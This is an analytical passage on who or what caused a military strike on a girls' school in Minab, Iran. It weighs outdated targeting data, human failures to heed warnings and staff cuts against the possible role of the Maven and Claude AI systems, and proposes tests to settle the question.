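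How harshly to judge the people who ignored the warnings depends partly on how many targets carried one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets did, and each re-check took 30 minutes. Re-checking all 600 would have taken 300 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 25 analysts. If only 20 targets carried a warning, one analyst could have re-checked them in ten hours, and ignoring the warnings would be much harder to defend. The alert log would show how many targets carried a warning and whether Minab was one of them.

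### Whether the AI, the data or people caused the strike

Some headlines blame the software. Erfan's says the Pentagon "blames AI", but the article describes outdated intelligence, staff cuts and reliance on AI as failures that compounded one another. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Maven and Claude as "alleged" systems in the case. The evidence against Claude is especially weak, and nobody has shown publicly that it processed this site. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had considered whether AI models were to blame, and that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

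The case against Maven is stronger, because Bloomberg's sources say it recommended the site. But if Maven only repeated the database's label, staff using the same database by hand might have nominated the school too. It would help to know whether Maven's data sources, which numbered 179 at CENTCOM in 2024, included the system containing the 2019 correction. If they did, Maven could have detected the contradiction but didn't. Otherwise, even a perfect model would have needed other evidence of the error, such as a recent image or the school's website.

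The Guardian's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* attributes the error to the database. In *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, Ali and Stewart (2026) also report that sources pointed to old targeting data. This explanation has the broadest support because even accounts that differ about the software describe the intelligence as out of date. Investigators could test it by rerunning Maven with a corrected entry for the school. If Maven no longer recommended the school, the old entry was necessary for the recommendation. If it still did, perhaps because of activity at the base next door, the model itself would be faulty.

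However, people decided how to store the 2019 correction, which specialists to dismiss and how much to check the first day's targets, so the stale entry does not fully explain the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a judgement about the people who relied on it. CNN's account supports this reading most directly, and the alert log, the approval record and the orders given to the targeting staff could confirm or refute it. If the log showed no alert for Minab, the case against the approving commanders would be much weaker, but this would not weaken the case against those who had removed the specialists.

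More than one of these explanations can be true. If a correct entry, a heeded warning or a specialist's review would each have prevented the strike, then the lack of each was a but-for cause, and it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. On the public evidence, the outdated entry and human failures to check it were probably both necessary for the strike. It is much less certain whether Maven was necessary. Even if it added no error of its own, it may have contributed by shortening the work during which an analyst might have opened a recent picture.

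The history of the target folder would be the best evidence of Maven's role. If staff had nominated the school by hand years earlier, Maven probably just repeated an old mistake in a new list. If the site first became a target in late February, when Maven produced its recommendations, investigators could give new analysts the same sources without Maven's output and count how many select the site.
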